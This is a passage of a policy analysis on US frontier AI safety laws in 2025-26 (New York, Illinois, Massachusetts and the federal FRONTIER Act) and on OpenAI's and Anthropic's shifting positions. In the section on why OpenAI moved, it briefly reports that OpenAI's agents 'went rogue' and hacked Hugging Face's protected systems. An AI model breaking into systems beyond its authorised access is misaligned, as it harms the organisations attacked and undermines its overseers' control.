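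The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, won back some of their provisions. Developers would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed to match California, and would have to report whenever they reasonably believed one had occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors also won more detailed safety plans and a new state office to oversee AI. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the spending-based test. They also lost a requirement for outside audits, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

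After Hochul signed the law on 19 December, OpenAI's Chris Lehane praised it, saying "the combination of the Empire State with the Golden State is a big step". He still thought a single federal standard was best (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group, also welcomed the law for reducing "patchwork policy".

OpenAI's praise for the final version of New York's bill is poor evidence that the company had come to favour regulation. That version was much weaker than the one the legislature had passed, and OpenAI praised it after the outcome was settled, mainly because it resembled California's law. Anthropic welcomed it for much the same reason, so their responses do little to distinguish the two companies.

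### Attempts to override state laws

Congress twice refused to bar state AI laws in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The Senate ended the first attempt in July by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters of preemption then tried to add a similar block to the annual defence bill, but Republican leaders left it out (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

President Trump's executive order of 11 December relied on his existing powers to sue states and withhold some federal broadband money. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

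In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that a law such as Colorado's AI Act is invalid wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. As of 29 November 2026, no statute supported any of the administration's efforts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

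xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement. Colorado's law dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI's lawsuit seems inconsistent with Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, but someone could reasonably oppose the Colorado law while supporting safety rules for frontier models.

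ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

Nearly everyone in this dispute says a federal law would be better than separate state laws. Anthropic said so when it endorsed SB 53, OpenAI said so in New York, and both of the rival election networks would accept a national standard. Even Bores told Transformer that the best version of the RAISE Act would be federal, though he added that "the optimal version is one that exists". The parties disagree about how strict the federal law should be, whether states may act before Congress does, and whether they may go further afterwards.

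### Illinois and the first outside audits

In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for causing the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection extended to cases where AI helped someone make or use a nuclear or biological weapon. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

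OpenAI was asking Illinois for protection from lawsuits over roughly the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent.

A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, which combined the disclosure duties of the California and New York laws with an annual outside audit. The sponsors announced it on 13 May. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that both companies had backed it throughout.

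OpenAI's support for SB 315 is much better evidence of a change than its praise for the RAISE Act. OpenAI stated its support before the vote, and it accepted a duty that California and New York had both dropped from their bills.

The audit requirement is modest, though. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough or the model is dangerous. If a company writes only that it "may" consult outside experts, the auditor has no commitment to check.

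Legislators also made concessions, delaying the audits until 2028 and stating that the law gives private citizens no new right to sue. Other amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what the audit should cover and how to protect trade secrets. Those amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a safety group. OpenAI did not get the immunity it had sought in April, because ruling out new lawsuits under SB 315 does not affect ordinary lawsuits over harm.

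OpenAI did get something close to a common rulebook. The newspaper group CNHI reported that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois to help build a "de facto" national standard. The Illinois law also preempts local rules by barring the state's cities and counties from regulating AI themselves, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Most trade associations did not follow the two developers. NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 315, arguing that certified auditors and agreed safety standards did not yet exist. TechNet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had joined, told a Senate committee that the state would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations".

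The associations' concern about standards was reasonable, because two auditors could read the same vague framework differently. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits. The delay gives the firms until 2028 to agree on methods.

Investors' groups were divided, with Build American AI for the bill and another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz against it.

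### The split over Massachusetts

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate went further than Illinois did: it would have required large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models posed catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Its sponsors had put it in a larger economic development bill, and in early September 2026 a conference committee still had to decide whether to keep it.

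Anthropic and safety groups supported the Massachusetts AI safety bill, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to the committee and to Senator Barry Finegold on 18 and 19 August, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead.

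An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company kept its promises, so a company with an undemanding plan can pass easily. An evaluator in Massachusetts would have examined the models, so a weak plan would not have protected a company from a bad result. A developer would have faced nine of these evaluations over three years, compared with three audits in Illinois.

OpenAI had given its main reason a month earlier. Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews", which he thought federal experts could do better. This objection is reasonable, because testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes rare skills, and sometimes classified information that no state has. But Massachusetts proposed using independent evaluators, not its own officials, so the objection applies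 mainly to choosing the evaluators and acting on their findings.

On 9 September Lehane listed "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI had supported. This is consistent with the August letters, since OpenAI wanted Illinois-style audits in Massachusetts. But his list did not mention that OpenAI opposed the most demanding part of the proposal.

Anthropic's critics also have a better argument about the Massachusetts proposal than they had about SB 53. Frequent evaluations might have added less to Anthropic's costs than to its rivals', because Amodei promised that same month to give outside evaluators wide access to the company. However, OpenAI and Google could easily have paid for evaluators. Anthropic would also have given up some control, because it can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement but not from a legal duty.

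Despite Google's opposition, its leaders were open to some oversight. Demis Hassabis had proposed his self-regulatory body that summer, and the companies would have had much more say in it than in a state law.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill with the best prospects began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft published in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA). The draft combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

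On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements depend on the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The new bill's preemption was narrower. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply their general laws to AI companies and regulate businesses that use AI. The auditing provision would probably block a rule like the one in Massachusetts.

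On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers at a round table in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside review. In July Lehane had already listed independent audits among the things a federal law should require, but OpenAI's support for such a requirement in a bill before Congress was new in September.

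A company that supports only parts of a bill commits itself to less than one that endorses it, since it can still oppose the rest. OpenAI had set out its own terms six days earlier in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wrote that safety rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and should not become a way to restrict open-weight models. He also called for mandatory national rules, and wrote that the states' common safeguards could become a baseline that "Congress can ultimately codify".

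OpenAI could support the duties in the FRONTIER Act's summary without giving up its main objection to federal regulation, because those duties do not require developers to get government approval before they release a model. Altman went to Washington in early June to argue against such a requirement, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). A week later Amodei asked for a federal power to block dangerous models, and this remained the most important disagreement between the two companies.

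The bill's preemption provision changed most. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version with "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Targeted News Service reported that the full text was still to come.

Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident. If it set a ceiling, New York's 72-hour deadline would disappear. If it set a floor, the 72-hour deadline would stay, and a state with no deadline would get the federal one. Some comparisons would be harder, such as when a state required more frequent but less thorough audits, and somebody would have to decide whether its law was "more protective".

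Floor preemption would still let any state add stricter rules, so it offers developers much less of the uniformity that OpenAI had asked for. If OpenAI supports the updated bill, it will be accepting audits without the limit on state laws that accompanied them in July. Anthropic faces a similar choice, because its own draft bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden significant parts of state law.

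The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted no significant federal action on AI before the elections. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto would take many Republican votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that this favours a narrow law over a demanding one. The need for Republican votes also makes the developers' support more valuable, because Republican members may want to know whether the companies would accept the bill.

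### Positions by December 2026

The table continues the earlier one, which ended with SB 53. A dash means that the company's own position is unclear.

| Company or group | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Evaluations every four months (Massachusetts) | Federal rules and preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported the final version | Support, with requests for amendments | Support | Wants a national standard; its own draft would have overridden many state laws |
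| OpenAI | Supported the final version | Support | Oppose; asked the state to copy Illinois | Wants a national standard; supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including audits |
| Google | Lobbied on it; position unclear | — | Oppose | Favoured preemption in 2025; Hassabis has since proposed an oversight body |
| Meta | Lobbied on it; belongs to a group that campaigned against it | — | — | Favoured preemption in 2025 |
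| Microsoft | — | — | — | Lobbyists acting for it favoured preemption in 2025 |
| xAI | — | — | — | Sued Colorado over a different kind of AI law |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Backed lobbying for a veto | A group it backs opposed the bill | — | Favoured preemption in 2025; its founders fund Leading the Future, which wants national rules in place of state ones |
| Trade associations | NetChoice and Chamber of Progress opposed it; Tech:NYC welcomed the final version | NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it; TechNet objected to the audits | — | Several supported the ten-year freeze in 2025 |

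A dash does not show that a developer supported a bill. Developers that dislike a bill can let an industry association oppose it publicly, as several did with SB 53, and avoid a quarrel with the legislators who will write the next one.

### Why OpenAI moved

OpenAI changed its position in several steps over thirteen months, and the dates rule out some simple explanations.

| Date | OpenAI's position | What had recently happened |
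|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Asks California to accept European or federal commitments in place of its own rules | The Senate had rejected the freeze on state laws |
| December 2025 | Welcomes the rewritten RAISE Act | Trump had signed his order against state laws |
| April 2026 | Supports protection from liability in Illinois | Anthropic announced its Mythos model the same month |
| May 2026 | Supports annual audits in Illinois | OpenAI staff challenged Lehane over Leading the Future the same month |
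| Early June 2026 | Opposes government approval of models | Trump had asked developers for advance notice of powerful models |
| 15 July 2026 | Supports the three state laws but warns of "policy creep" | Illinois had enacted SB 315 |
| 29 July 2026 | Altman supports federal legislation | OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Asks Massachusetts to copy Illinois | Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act |
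| September 2026 | Calls for mandatory national rules, endorses four more California bills and supports parts of the FRONTIER Act | OpenAI had seen what it called a jump in capabilities |

The oldest explanation for these steps, and the one that fits the most of them, is a wish for uniform rules. Lehane warned of a patchwork of state rules in his letter to Newsom in August 2025. By mid-2026 OpenAI had developed a strategy it called "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and Congress later adopts them nationally. Its federal blueprint of 2 June proposed to codify the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. This wish accounts for OpenAI's praise of the rewritten RAISE Act and its opposition in Massachusetts.

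A desire for matching state laws does not fully explain OpenAI's position in Illinois. A company that wanted only that would have asked Illinois to copy California and New York and drop the audits. OpenAI may have expected audits to come anyway, or thought that accepting a mild form would discourage a harsher one.

Uniformity also doesn't explain why OpenAI endorsed four more California bills on 9 September. Two concerned outside assessors and auditors, one covered chatbots for children, and one required gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before but reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". OpenAI risked fairly little by endorsing the bills, because the legislature had already passed all four and the one on gene synthesis would mostly bind other companies. But the chatbot bill would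 place real duties on OpenAI, including age checks and audits.

OpenAI's security failures probably influenced its tone. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (29 July 2026) reported that the company had "changed tack after two of its agents went rogue", and that Altman now supported legislation to slow AI development. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, he did not discuss specific proposals.

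Lehane's two essays show the same change. In July he warned of "chaos at the state level", but in September he wanted states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted. He also proposed that developers promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models had broken into, as OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face.

The Hugging Face hack happened in July, so it cannot explain why OpenAI accepted audits in May. After the hack, OpenAI still did not accept the Massachusetts evaluations in August. The hack seems to have made the company more eager for federal rules, but not to have changed much about what it would accept from a state.

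The April announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model fits the dates in Illinois somewhat better. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterward, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such dangers. OpenAI could have concluded that stricter rules were coming and that it should help write them. But the timing is loose, because OpenAI was still supporting the liability shield in April.

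Fear of lawsuits explains less of OpenAI's change in position. Its huge consumer audience exposes it to lawsuits from people who say ChatGPT harmed them, which may be why it supported the liability shield and later the bill on children's chatbots. But if this fear had been its main reason for accepting audits, it would have had good reason to insist on legal protection in exchange. OpenAI supported SB 315 without that protection, and Lehane did not ask for any in September.

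The public favoured regulation well before OpenAI changed its position. In October 2025, Transformer cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act. The November 2026 election results came too late to cause any of these steps, though OpenAI may have anticipated them. In September, when Republicans still controlled both houses, Lehane wrote that "Congress should act before it adjourns". Philip Morris had reasoned similarly about tobacco, expecting milder terms from a Republican Congress than from a later Democratic one. Lehane's stated reason was that AI was advancing quickly, and OpenAI could have had both motives.

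The influence of Anthropic's example is the hardest to isolate. Lehane does not credit Anthropic in either essay. He writes that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53", although its best-known intervention before the vote was the letter asking Newsom for a way around state rules. OpenAI evidently came to want to be associated with SB 53, and Anthropic had helped make the law respectable by showing that a large developer could accept it.

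The case that Anthropic influenced its competitors is strongest in Illinois. Two competitors supported the same audits there before OpenAI's worst security failure, and Anthropic had helped settle the details. But OpenAI may have decided on its own that a third matching law was worth accepting an audit. In Massachusetts, OpenAI could not both follow Anthropic and keep the states' rules uniform, and it chose uniformity.
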